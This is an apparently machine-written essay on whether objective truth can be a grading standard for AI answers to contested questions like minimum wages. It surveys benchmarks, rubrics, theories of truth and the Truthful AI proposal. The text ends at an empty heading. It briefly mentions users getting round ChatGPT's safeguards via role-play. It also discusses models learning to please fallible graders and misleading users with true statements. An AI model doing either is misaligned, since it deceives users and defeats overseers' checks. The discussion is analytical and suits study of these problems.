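# Objective truth as a standard for AI answers to questions without consensus

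## The question and why it arises for AI systems

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to write new text, including answers to questions. People ask these systems, the best known of which is ChatGPT, for plain facts, but also whether a policy works or a war was justified. Developers and governments want the answers to be true and objective. That standard is clear for a question about a chemical's boiling point but much less clear for a contested question, meaning one on which informed people give incompatible answers and no accepted procedure has settled the matter.

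The request has practical consequences because developers routinely grade their models' answers in training and testing. Training grades change how a model answers later, and test grades determine which model developers can advertise as accurate. Anyone who wants true answers to contested questions therefore needs a grader that can tell true answers from false ones, and it is not obvious that such a grader can exist.

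### How graders score an answer

The simplest way to grade a model's answer is to compare it with a reference answer, which the grader treats as correct and engineers also call the ground truth. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for testing models) and found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference. Another language model judged answers in 17.1%, and people rated them in 13.0%. The sample ends in 2024, and grading by models has probably become more common since.

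*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives "What is the capital of France?" as an example of a question about a stable fact. The reference answer is "Paris". In the part of the test that covers knowledge from memory, a judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. It marks the answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, or "unknown" if it cannot tell whether the two answers match. "Paris, on the Seine" is correct, "Lyon" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The judge model doesn't need to know anything about France, because the people who wrote the answer key have already determined the correct answer, and it only has to check whether two short pieces of text mean the same thing.

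*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes how a team at OpenAI wrote such an answer key. Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions, each of which had to have "a single, indisputable answer". One human trainer wrote a question and an answer and linked to a supporting web page. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the questions, and after reviewing the mismatches the team estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. People write the reference answers and can get them wrong even when the questions are chosen to have indisputable answers, although a naval record would presumably settle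 Nixon's case. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, still uses a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions.

Human raters can judge responses without an answer key. In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) describe how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT released in 2022. Forty workers read several responses to the same prompt and picked the best, following instructions to favour helpful, truthful and harmless responses. OpenAI then adjusted the model to produce more responses like the ones they picked. A rater who knows or looks up the capital of France will prefer "Paris" to "Lyon". But the procedure records preferences, and raters can also prefer an answer for its tone or because it agrees with what they already think.

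In mathematics and programming a computer can often check an answer automatically, and developers use the result of the check directly in training. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how this approach runs out on open-ended tasks, where no program can verify correctness, and how developers turned to rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model in the role of AI judge decides, for each criterion, whether the response meets it. In the version that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use for medical questions, every criterion carries a positive or negative weight, and the score is

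score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the response meets) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

Plesner and colleagues call the perfect grader an oracle, a judge that always returns the true verdict, and hold that people and models can only approximate it. In their experiments, three leading models served as reference judges, while other, mostly cheaper models graded answers during training. Closer agreement with the reference judges did not always mean better training. On one set of medical tasks, a model scored 0.37 when trained under a judge with higher agreement and 0.46 when trained under one with lower agreement. Because the reference judges also awarded these final scores, the experiment is good evidence of how far one model can stand in for another as a grader, but it doesn't show how close any of them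 comes to the oracle.

### A question without an answer key

Unlike the question of what the capital of France is, "Do minimum wage increases hurt low-paid workers?" is a question that economists, employers and trade unions have argued over for decades.

Suppose the person writing the reference answer chooses "no". Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge. For example, when the reference answer to a football question is Wout Weghorst, the reply that Weghorst scored and perhaps van Dijk did too counts as wrong. A model that replied "most gain, but some lose their jobs" would therefore probably be marked wrong if the reference answer were "no", and might well be marked wrong if it were "yes". A confident one-word answer would get full marks or none, depending on who wrote the reference answer.

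In practice, the test's builders would exclude the question. For SimpleQA, a second trainer had to confirm that each question had an indisputable answer, and the team removed those that did not. Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to mark an answer as inaccurate if the topic was disputed and they could find both support and contradiction online, and to discard the question unless a simple correction could fix it. These rules are sensible for building a reliable test, but they also make a high score weak evidence about how a model handles disputed matters.

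Different panels of human raters might give different results. *GrowLoop* (2026), a study of how to evaluate conversations with AI systems, had a fixed panel of experts rate each response, and they were unanimous on only about half. The study concludes that forcing a single ground truth on the rest "would be arbitrary". Its raters disagreed about things like tone and whether to offer advice, so the finding does not directly apply to economics, where one of two raters may be mistaken. In either case, the average rating measures what that panel preferred.

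Giving an AI judge a rubric moves the difficulty to the person who writes the rubric. A rubric for a question about minimum wages might award 5 points for stating that many workers' pay rises and 5 for mentioning lost jobs or hours, and deduct 4 for claiming that economists agree. A response that does all three scores (5 + 5 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.6. Another author, who thinks job losses are too small to matter, might deduct points for dwelling on them, and the same response would score lower. Both scores are calculated exactly, but from criteria that already contain the author's view of minimum wages.

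Part of the trouble is that the question combines several questions. One is empirical and concerns what happens to jobs, hours and pay. The answer can vary with the size of the increase, the wages employers already pay in the area and the period studied. It also depends on what would have happened without the increase, which researchers have to estimate because nobody can observe it.

The word "hurt" is also what philosophers call a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. For example, a worker might do 30 hours a week at $12 an hour until the minimum wage rises to $15 and her employer cuts her to 24 hours. She still earns $360 a week, for six fewer hours of work. The payroll data don't show whether this hurt her. She has gained if she wanted time with her children, but she may have lost a good deal if she was counting on extra shifts to get a permanent post.

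Finally, answering the question requires weighing gains against losses. Suppose everyone accepts these invented figures: 100 people work 30 hours a week at $12, and after the rise to $15, three lose their jobs and 97 keep their hours. Total weekly pay rises from $36,000 to $43,650. Each of the 97 gains $90 a week, and each of the three loses $360. Someone who judges by the total will deny that the increase hurt low-paid workers, while someone who puts the worst-off first may well say that it did. They disagree even though they accept the same facts about jobs, hours and pay. The sentence is therefore a mixed claim, one whose truth depends on both facts and value judgements.

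### Turning a notion into a measurement

To operationalise a notion is to replace it with a procedure that yields a measurable result. Bean and colleagues give the example of a well-known benchmark that operationalises "multi-step mathematical reasoning" as the share of grade-school word problems for which a model's final answer matches the answer key. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the notion it is named after. A model might get the word problems right because it saw them in training, in which case the score would be weak evidence of its reasoning ability. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented some evidence of construct validity. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a definition that other researchers contest.

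The term comes from psychology. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wanted a way to assess tests of things like anxiety, for which there is no agreed standard to check the test against. One of their examples is temperature, a notion that began with some things feeling hotter than others. The length of a column of mercury turned out to rise and fall with felt heat, though it does not look like a measure of that feeling. Different observers got the same readings, which revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. Later the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of tiny particles, showed why the mercury expands. By then people treated the thermometer as the standard and could say that someone had misjudged a temperature by touch.

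NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, gives readings from thermometers with different liquids, all set to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already have to know the temperature, which is what the thermometers were meant to measure. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault partly avoided this circularity by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5 and one in ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about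 340 degrees.

Agreement of this kind is only a minimum condition, because instruments can agree for reasons unrelated to what they are meant to measure. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed less when given relevant knowledge. In one set of tests, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Much of the earlier agreement seems to have come from the judges responding to features such as fluency and length.

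Realists about measurement hold that temperature existed before thermometers and that better instruments came closer to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach held that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard. Another physicist, Percy Bridgman, went further and wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. Most philosophers and psychologists now regard that view as extreme and outmoded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). It would also fit truth poorly, because if "true" meant "marked correct by the grader", no grader could make a mistake, and there would be no reason to prefer a careful grader to a careless one.

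Bridgman's practical advice has held up better. He worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and he insisted that a new method should give the same results as the old one wherever both could be used. A grader of AI answers can pass this check on settled questions, such as capital cities and boiling points. On contested questions there is no older method to compare it with, so anyone using the grader has to assume, without a test, that its accuracy on settled questions carries over.

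### Two ways the project can fail

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler definition of validity than the one that grew out of Cronbach and Meehl's work. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A test of whether answers to contested questions are true can fail either condition.

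There may be no fact to measure. In the example of the 100 workers, perhaps nothing makes it true or false that the gains of the 97 outweigh the losses of the three. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, take roughly this view of questions such as what a policy is worth. They write that accuracy is undefined without an answer key. They propose testing instead whether a model's answers are coherent, though they add that coherent answers need not be correct. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would dispute this starting point, since they think one way of weighing the gains and losses could be the right one.

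Or there may be a fact that no available method can establish. Whether a particular increase eliminated 500 jobs in a particular city over three years seems to have an answer, at least once someone defines what counts as a job. But the answer depends on how many jobs there would have been without the increase, and two competent teams can estimate that number differently, with no third method good enough to decide between them. A grader who sided with one team would be scoring answers by whether they agreed with that team.

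If there is a fact to find, better data may bring a measure closer to it, and in the meantime a model can sensibly say how likely each answer is. More data will not help if there is no fact, and a probability would not refer to anything. The two cases can look the same from the outside, because informed people may keep disagreeing in both, and a single question, such as the one about minimum wages, can contain both.

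The choice of grader is also partly political. Munn and colleagues argue that what engineers call ground truth always reflects people's decisions about which texts to train on, whom to hire as raters and what to tell them. These decisions hardly matter when the question is the capital of France, since any competent person would write the same answer key. But when the question is about minimum wages, the people who write the key or rubric may be settling a disagreement about values for everyone who asks. More than a billion people now use AI systems, and most will never see what those people wrote.

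## What "true" could mean to a grader

People who write answer keys rarely define "true", and they don't need to for a question like "What is the capital of France?" Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and each suggests a different rule for marking an answer about minimum wages. Two earlier claims can serve as test cases. The jobs claim is that an increase eliminated 500 jobs in a particular city. The harm claim is that an increase hurt the group of 100 workers in which 97 gained pay and three lost their jobs.

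### Correspondence and coherence

According to the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) illustrates this with the belief that the opera singer Samuel Ramey sings. The belief is true because the world contains a fact with the same parts, Ramey and singing, in the same arrangement. If there is no fact of Ramey dancing, the belief that he dances is false.

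The grader marks an answer true if and only if the world is as the answer describes it. This rule gives a definite verdict on the jobs claim, provided there is a fact about how many jobs the city would have had without the increase, but it includes no method for finding that fact. The harm claim is harder to grade because it needs a fact about how the gains of the 97 weigh against the losses of the three. If no such fact exists, "the increase was good on balance" and "the increase was bad on balance" are both false, because there is no fact for either to match.

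Coherence theorists hold that a claim is true if it fits a particular set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that consistency is not enough for fit, because two contradictory claims can each be consistent with the same set. For example, beliefs only about wages are consistent with the claim that 500 jobs were lost and with the claim that none were. Most versions therefore require that the set entail the claim, or that the claim and the set help to explain each other. A grader would mark an answer true if the chosen set supported it in the required way.

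A coherence theory must also specify whose beliefs make up the set. Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that almost any claim coheres with some set of propositions, and the encyclopedia's example is "Jane Austen was hanged for murder". Coherence theorists reply that only sets people actually believe count, and nobody believes the one that supports Austen's hanging. That reply doesn't help much with minimum wages, where each side has a coherent set of beliefs that many people hold. Some theorists choose the largest consistent set that people now believe, but two sets could be equally large. The theory also has the odd consequence that if no one's beliefs support any particular number of lost jobs, no number is the true one, even though the city's employers either cut those jobs because of the increase or did not.

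### The end of inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (Peirce, 1878) gives the example of scientists who measure the speed of light by different methods, one using the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and another the apparent movement of stars. Their results differ at first but converge as each scientist improves their method.

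The corresponding rule is to mark an answer true if everyone who investigated for long enough would accept it. Nobody can apply this rule today. A grader can only guess what conclusion research on minimum wages, for example, will eventually reach, and that guess may be wrong while the research continues.

Some questions may never be settled, an objection Peirce considered under the name "buried secrets". He replied that nobody can know what a million years of investigation would reveal, and pointed out that people had recently learned what distant stars are made of. The jobs claim is difficult for a different reason, because it compares the city with a version of itself that never existed. Peirce wrote in the same essay that what would happen in circumstances that do not arise is not a question of fact, only of how to arrange the facts most clearly. On that view, two teams with different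 estimates of the lost jobs might both be free of error. But the view fits badly with his later definition of truth as what inquiry would reach if it went on indefinitely, since that too describes circumstances that may never arise.

Peirce's followers usually also apply the idea to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) cites Cheryl Misak, who holds that moral beliefs must be responsive to evidence and argument. On this view, the harm claim would be true if people who kept examining such cases came to accept it, but no one knows whether they would.

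William James tied truth to usefulness in the long run. Under his definition, a grader would judge how helpful an answer is. Russell objected that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. For example, a campaigner for a wage increase may find it useful to believe that it won't reduce employment, whether or not that is true.

### Deflationism, pluralism and relativism

Deflationists think all these definitions try to explain too much. In their view, to say that the jobs claim is true is just to say that the increase eliminated 500 jobs, and there is little or nothing more to explain. The word "true" is still useful for generalising, as in "Everything a Pope says is true", which stands for an endless list of statements. Similarly, a developer who wants a model's answers to be true wants it to answer that the increase eliminated 500 jobs only if it did, and likewise for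 every other answer.

A deflationist grader marks an answer true when she would assert it herself. To grade the jobs claim, she needs economics but not philosophy. To grade the harm claim, she needs a view about the 97 and the three, and a grader with a different view will give the opposite mark. Deflationism has no further test to decide between them, so they have to go back to arguing about the workers.

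Pluralists such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch hold that claims can be true in more than one way. Lynch compares truth to a role that different properties can fill. Correspondence might fill it for claims about material objects, while something closer to being well supported by argument might fill it for moral claims. A grader would decide what sort of claim an answer makes and then apply the rule for that sort. The jobs claim would fall under correspondence, but the harm claim falls partly under each rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* lists the problem of separating domains among the standard objections to pluralism. A pluralist could grade the parts of the harm claim separately but would still need a rule for grading the whole claim.

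According to the philosopher John MacFarlane's relativism, the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them. "Liquorice is tasty" is true as assessed by someone who likes liquorice and false as assessed by someone who doesn't, no matter who said it. This is one way to explain how two people can disagree without either being mistaken. If the harm claim works the same way, it is true as assessed by someone who puts the worst-off first and may be false as assessed by someone who goes by the total. A grader would have to state which standard it used, and a single score for all users would apply one standard to everyone. The truth of the jobs claim would not vary in this way, because the number of jobs doesn't depend on what the assessor cares about.

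### The argument that nobody grades truth

Several of these rules are impossible to follow directly, which suggests a more general doubt:

1. A grader can only apply a procedure, such as comparing an answer with a key, counting votes or checking criteria.
2. Every procedure can pass a false answer or fail a true one.
3. A grade therefore reports what the procedure returned, whether or not the answer was true.
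4. So nobody ever grades truth itself.

The doubt is much older than AI. David (2016), in *Anti-Realism*, quotes a version from Immanuel Kant's logic lectures of 1800: I can compare my knowledge of an object with the object only by knowing the object, so my knowledge has to confirm itself. Rorty (1998) gives a modern version in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?* If I doubt one of my beliefs, I can only look for reasons for and against it, so assessing whether the belief is true and assessing whether it is justified are "the same activity".

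The first premise is hard to deny, since even looking out of the window to see if it is raining is a procedure. The second is also plausible. Computer-checked proofs may come closest to an exception, but someone can still translate a question into the wrong formula. One could avoid the second premise by defining truth as whatever some procedure returns, but Russell's objection to James applies again, because it always makes sense to ask whether a belief that passed the test is really true.

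The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. As David argues, a definition of something need not include a procedure for detecting it. People could recognise water by its look and taste long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. A mercury column measures temperature, although its length is not temperature. A person can learn the colour of a shirt by looking at it, without comparing a belief about the shirt with reality. Likewise, an economist who grades the jobs claim by studying payroll records is investigating jobs. If she would have reached a different verdict had the jobs survived, her verdict depends on whether the claim is true, even though she can make mistakes.

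The idealist philosopher Brand Blanshard made a related argument in 1939. He reasoned that coherence is our test of truth and that nothing guarantees coherent beliefs match an outside world, so truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher later pointed out that this follows only if the test is infallible. If coherence is a good but fallible test, truth could still consist in something else, such as matching the outside world.

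AI researchers have sometimes made the same move from a test of truth to a definition of it. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked groups of workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. For a sentence linking a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some chose "cause" and others "side effect". From disagreements like this, they concluded that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closest to consensus. But the workers were judging what a sentence expressed, which is different from medical fact, and the experiments depend on that difference. When a sentence said only that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, medical experts marked haemophilia as the cause because they knew it was. The other workers read more literally and marked no relation. Aroyo and Welty count this against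 the experts as annotators, but they do not suggest that the workers' reading changed what causes the disease.

The sceptical argument therefore proves too much, since it would also imply that nobody can grade the answer "Paris" for truth or take a temperature. But David concedes that while a chemist can confirm that a liquid is water by testing for H₂O, no comparable test detects correspondence directly. A grader can only investigate the question again by other means, and on contested questions those means are also in dispute. This supports a more modest conclusion, that a procedure may well respond to the truth on such questions but nobody can establish how often it errs.

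Rorty would ask why anyone should keep a notion of truth that never affects what a grader does. Price (2026) argues that it does affect what people do. If graders only had to be sincere and have good evidence of their own, two who met both standards could reach opposite verdicts on the jobs claim and see no need to resolve the disagreement. Because they also care about truth, each takes the other's verdict as a sign that one of them is wrong, which gives them a reason to compare data.

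### Training against a fallible grader

The thermometer comparison omits that training changes a model to get better grades, whereas the weather doesn't change in response to a thermometer. Suppose that half of a model's 100 answers are true, and that a grader approves 45 of the 50 true ones and 10 of the 50 false ones. The approval rate is 55%, close to the 50% of answers that are true. Training then rewards whatever the grader approves of, which includes accuracy but also a careful tone and a sentence on each side of the argument. A model can learn to produce the last two without being right. Suppose that after training, 60 answers are true, and the grader approves 57 of those and 30 of the 40 false ones. The approval rate has risen by 32 percentage points, while the share of true answers has risen by 10.

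These figures are invented, and the gap might not widen. If the grader catches nearly every false answer, a model can do little to improve its score except give more true answers. But if the gap widened on contested questions, nobody would notice, because the 30 false answers that passed would look just like the 57 true ones.

Munn and colleagues raise the related worry that training on human feedback can improve a model only superficially. On the day of ChatGPT's release in 2022, users got around its safeguards by asking it to pretend or to write a play, and it produced false and dangerous text. This is evidence that an early model's trained behaviour was easy to get around, but not quite evidence that the grades had drifted from the truth.

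### What raters meant by "true"

OpenAI told the workers who rated InstructGPT's answers to favour truthful ones, so they had to apply some notion of truth. According to Munn and colleagues, guidance for such labelling work can be both rigid and vague. Some tasks come with 50-page manuals full of examples that never define the underlying distinction, so workers use their own judgement in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledged considerable disagreement among the workers in its account of the project.

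Munn and colleagues find traces of several philosophical theories in the result. Training on internet text favours whatever people repeat most often, which resembles a consensus theory. The instruction to be helpful resembles James's view. A worker who rejects an answer because objects fall downwards is relying on correspondence. This is an interpretation, since nobody asked the workers what they took "truthful" to mean, but it shows that a single preference could combine several standards.

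A small experiment in the same paper shows that an answer can meet one standard and fail another. Munn and colleagues gave OpenAI's models the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times each and allowed one word in reply. Larger models without feedback training got it wrong as often as a quarter of the time, apparently because George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had made "five" a familiar ending. "Five" was a reasonable prediction of how the text might continue, but it was false as arithmetic. Training on the workers' preferences removed the error from all but one of the models, though any worker would have known the answer to this question.

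Psychologists have begun to study how people without philosophical training decide whether a statement is true. *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, divides the process into three questions: whether a statement can be true at all, whether it is true, and whether to assert it. People seem less willing to accept that a statement can be true or false when they regard the topic as subjective or the answer as unknowable. Some people see all moral claims this way, so one rater might try to determine whether the harm claim is true while another thinks there is nothing to determine.

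Oktar and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which participants knew exactly how accurate each statement was, yet came to opposite verdicts on whether it was true depending on whether its source meant to inform or to deceive. Possibly, people do not want to endorse a statement designed to mislead. A rater who thinks a company built its model to push a political line might therefore mark down an accurate sentence about wages, though the study did not test AI answers. Repetition alone also affects whether people judge a statement to be true.

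### Consensus as evidence

Although the philosophical accounts define truth differently, on all of them a grader who marks the jobs claim true is committed to the view that the increase eliminated 500 jobs. The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate theory of truth to preserve this link, and realists and their opponents can both accept that requirement. So a grader who marks an answer to a contested question true takes a position on the question, even if she says she only judges answers.

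Most of the accounts also treat consensus as evidence of truth, not as truth itself. If economists agree that the 500 jobs disappeared, that is a reason to believe it, provided they would have concluded otherwise had the jobs survived. Ten economists who all rely on the same flawed survey provide little more evidence than one. Peirce defined truth by the agreement that investigation would lead to, and wrote that an arbitrary claim would not become true even if people accepted it for as long as the human race lasts. For a deflationist, "everyone believes that 500 jobs disappeared" and "500 jobs disappeared" are different claims. On MacFarlane's view, the harm claim is true or false relative to an assessor's standards, so the agreement of 90 raters who go by the total does not change whether the claim is true by the standards of the ten who put the worst-off first.

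The exceptions are coherence theories that use the beliefs people hold now, and some of Rorty's remarks. In 1979 Rorty called truth no more than what our peers will let us get away with saying, which would make a panel's majority vote close to the definition of a true answer. He later admitted that the phrase was provocative. He also said that one ordinary use of "true" is to warn that a justified claim may still not be true, and this warning applies to a panel's verdict too.

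## Truthfulness and honesty as standards for what an AI asserts

A developer who can't tell which answers to contested questions are true might hold a model's assertions to a more modest standard. Truthfulness means asserting only what is true, whatever the speaker believes, and honesty means asserting only what the speaker believes. Both differ from accuracy, which most benchmarks score as the share of questions a model answers correctly.

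Suppose a wage increase eliminated 500 jobs, but a model has learned from a flawed survey that it eliminated none. If the model answers "none", it is honest but not truthful. If it answers "500" because the user seems to want a large number, it is truthful but not honest. If it answers "No comment", it asserts nothing, so it is both truthful and honest, but the answer doesn't improve its accuracy. High accuracy doesn't guarantee truthfulness. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong is 90% accurate but has asserted ten falsehoods, while one that gets 60 right and declines the other 40 is only 60% accurate but has asserted none.

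The fullest proposal for a truthfulness standard comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define the properties as follows:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is truthful. A system that never says anything is also truthful, so developers have to aim for informative answers too.

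### Why truthfulness and not honesty

Checking whether a model is honest requires knowing what it believes, and Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone can establish this for every kind of AI system. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one whose workings nobody can interpret. Responsibility can also be hard to assign in a large system with many parts. They compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, in which case the company has arguably lied even though she has not.

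They also worry that if a false statement brings some benefit, a system could pass an honesty test by coming to believe the falsehood, since the test only compares statements with beliefs. A truthfulness test prevents this because it compares statements with the facts.

This argument is strongest where someone can look up the answer. A grader checking whether a model's answer to the jobs claim is truthful has to settle the dispute between the two teams of economists, but to check whether it is honest, she only has to find out which team the model believes. If researchers learn to read models' beliefs reliably, honesty may be the easier standard to check on contested questions, though an honest model could still be wrong.

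### Negligent falsehoods

Nobody can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The rule applies regardless of why the system made the statement or whether anyone suffered harm. This makes it stricter than most laws on human falsehoods, which often require harm, an intention to deceive, or both.

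Evaluators would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using everything now known. They would then ask whether a system could have recognised this when the statement was made. They could do this by comparing the statement with what similar systems say. For example, a sales system might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales systems would have described the hats more truthfully.

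Another way is to have both the evaluators and a set of benchmark AI systems score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a model says that the increase eliminated no jobs. Evaluators who have since seen new payroll records give the statement 0.1. If the benchmark systems, using only information available at the time, give it 0.6, the model made an excusable mistake. If they give it 0.2, the statement was negligent.

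If evaluators graded a whole system by averaging over many statements, a lot of half-truths might outweigh one clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest counting each statement as (1 − accuracy)^a, where a higher value of a puts more weight on severe falsehoods. A draft protocol in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Truthful AI* sets a at 4 as a best guess. An outright falsehood then counts as 1, while four statements with an accuracy of 0.75 count as 4 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.016, in total. If a were 1, the four together would count as much as the outright falsehood.

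### Who would judge, and what they would do with disputes

Evans and colleagues describe certifiers, which would test a system before its release, and adjudicators, which would examine statements people complain about afterwards. Either could be a new organisation, a department of a technology company, a government standards body or something decentralised like Wikipedia. Cheap software would handle most complaints by predicting what a full investigation would find, so the few full investigations could use panels of experts, or juries with time to study the subject.

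Evans and colleagues use minimum wages as an example of a controversial topic. They would count a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment as negligent, because it is overconfident. They would allow a model to say that high minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, provided it adds that many people disagree. They would even let a model say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it admits that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. They want to allow such statements because the evaluators may be wrong, and a mistaken consensus lasts longer if nobody may question it.

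A model that followed these rules could still usefully report every survey of economists on the minimum wage and summarise the arguments on each side, and evaluators could check those reports for accuracy. But a model that cautiously says a given minimum wage increase reduced employment and one that cautiously says it didn't would both pass, although at most one of them is right. On contested questions, the standard therefore measures whether a model sounds suitably unsure, not whether its answer is true.

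Anyone applying the rule must also decide which questions are contested. One commenter on the forum page objects that people often disagree about this too. Someone who thinks the evidence on minimum wages is conclusive will see the caveat as a concession to people arguing in bad faith.

### Credibility and misleading truths

In *Truthfulness, standards and credibility*, Joe Collman (2022) argues that the proposal confuses its goal, truthfulness, with what anyone can measure. A certifier can only observe whether a system rarely says things that the certifier judges to be badly false, a property Collman calls credibility. Because the certifier is fallible, training a system to pass certification may make it more credible without making it more truthful.

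Collman's other main complaint is that the standard covers only explicit claims. For example, a model could answer a question about the wage increase by listing six restaurants that closed soon afterwards. Each statement would be true, but many readers would conclude that the increase caused the closures. A lack of confidence can also mislead. If most economists think the increase cost jobs, but a model known to be well informed answers that it has no idea, users may take that answer as a reason to distrust the economists.

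If a system's training rewards misleading people, a ban on false statements may just push it towards other ways of misleading them. Collman compares this to training a chess program to win without ever giving checkmate with its queen. Its opponents would lose in a different way but no less often. Certifying the system as truthful might also lead people to trust it more, including when it misleads them with true statements.

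Evans and colleagues anticipated part of this and suggested that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. A system that had misled the user would then have to admit it, refuse to answer or state a falsehood that an adjudicator could catch. Collman replies that a capable system that knows its user well could predict when that user won't ask. Certifiers could ask the questions themselves before the system is released, but they would have to guess what matters to each future user.

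The point about credibility seems right, though a certificate would still be useful if the certifier caught most clear falsehoods. The chess comparison is less general, because it depends on training that rewards misleading people. Collman believes adopting such a standard soon would do more harm than good, but is more confident that the problems need to be considered.

### A body that decides what is true

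Evans and colleagues themselves compare a central judge of truth to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a less dramatic version they describe, a government could appoint sympathetic judges to the adjudicating body, whose early verdicts favour the government's side. Later judges follow those verdicts as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the body has already approved, so the bias outlasts the people who introduced it. They give minimum wages as an example of a topic where the evidence is unclear and powerful groups want to influence the result.

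One commenter on the forum page fears that a respected certifying body would make matters worse. People might learn to distrust AI systems that obviously say whatever attracts clicks, but they would trust officially certified systems that repeated the official position. Collman adds that the pressure need not come from a government. If 95% of people hold a false belief and hate to hear it questioned, few companies or committees will defend a system that contradicts it.

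Evans and colleagues would guard against this by basing verdicts on evidence rather than precedent, and by letting a system state almost any view with a caveat. A system could even say that the adjudicators would probably reject its next claim. Certification could be voluntary, so developers would seek a certificate only if their customers wanted one. Several bodies could evaluate systems independently, so that no single group controlled the result.

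They concede that having more evaluators makes it more likely that some interest group captures at least one. A forum commenter argues that interest groups have already captured almost every influential evaluator to some degree, so adding evaluators raises the chance that at least one remains independent. Competition among evaluators protects people from a single official truth, but it doesn't help them decide which evaluator to believe. If trade unions and employers' groups each certified the systems they liked, a certificate on wage questions would mainly show which side favored the system.

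### Reading a claim strictly or loosely

Fact-checkers already do similar work on politicians' statements. A commenter on the forum page compares two verdicts by the American organisation PolitiFact, one on Donald Trump's claim that there were no guns whatsoever at an event and the other on Joe Biden's claim that certain people could not spread the coronavirus. Taken literally, both claims were false because there were exceptions. According to the commenter, PolitiFact read Trump's claim strictly and called it false, but read Biden's loosely and called it an exaggeration.

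One commenter replies that "whatsoever" rules out the loose reading, so Trump's claim deserves a slightly larger penalty, and that more precise rules could remove much of the discretion. Another answers that "cannot" is stronger than "did not", which would make Biden's claim the worse one. They reached opposite results even though they were trying to apply a precise rule to two short sentences. Another reply is that any checker makes some mistakes, so a fair assessment would cover all its verdicts and compare it with the alternatives. Two verdicts chosen by a critic are weak evidence of bias, but they show how much can depend on interpretation.

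Evans and colleagues propose scoring each reading of an ambiguous statement and weighting the scores by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume, so it scores 0.9 if 90% of listeners think of height. By the same method, the claim that the increase hurt the 100 workers would score 0.5 if half of listeners took it to mean that some workers lost out, which is true, and half took it to mean that total pay fell, which is false. That score reflects how people use the word "hurt", so it wouldn't help a grader judge whether the gains of the 97 outweigh the losses of the three.

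### TruthfulQA

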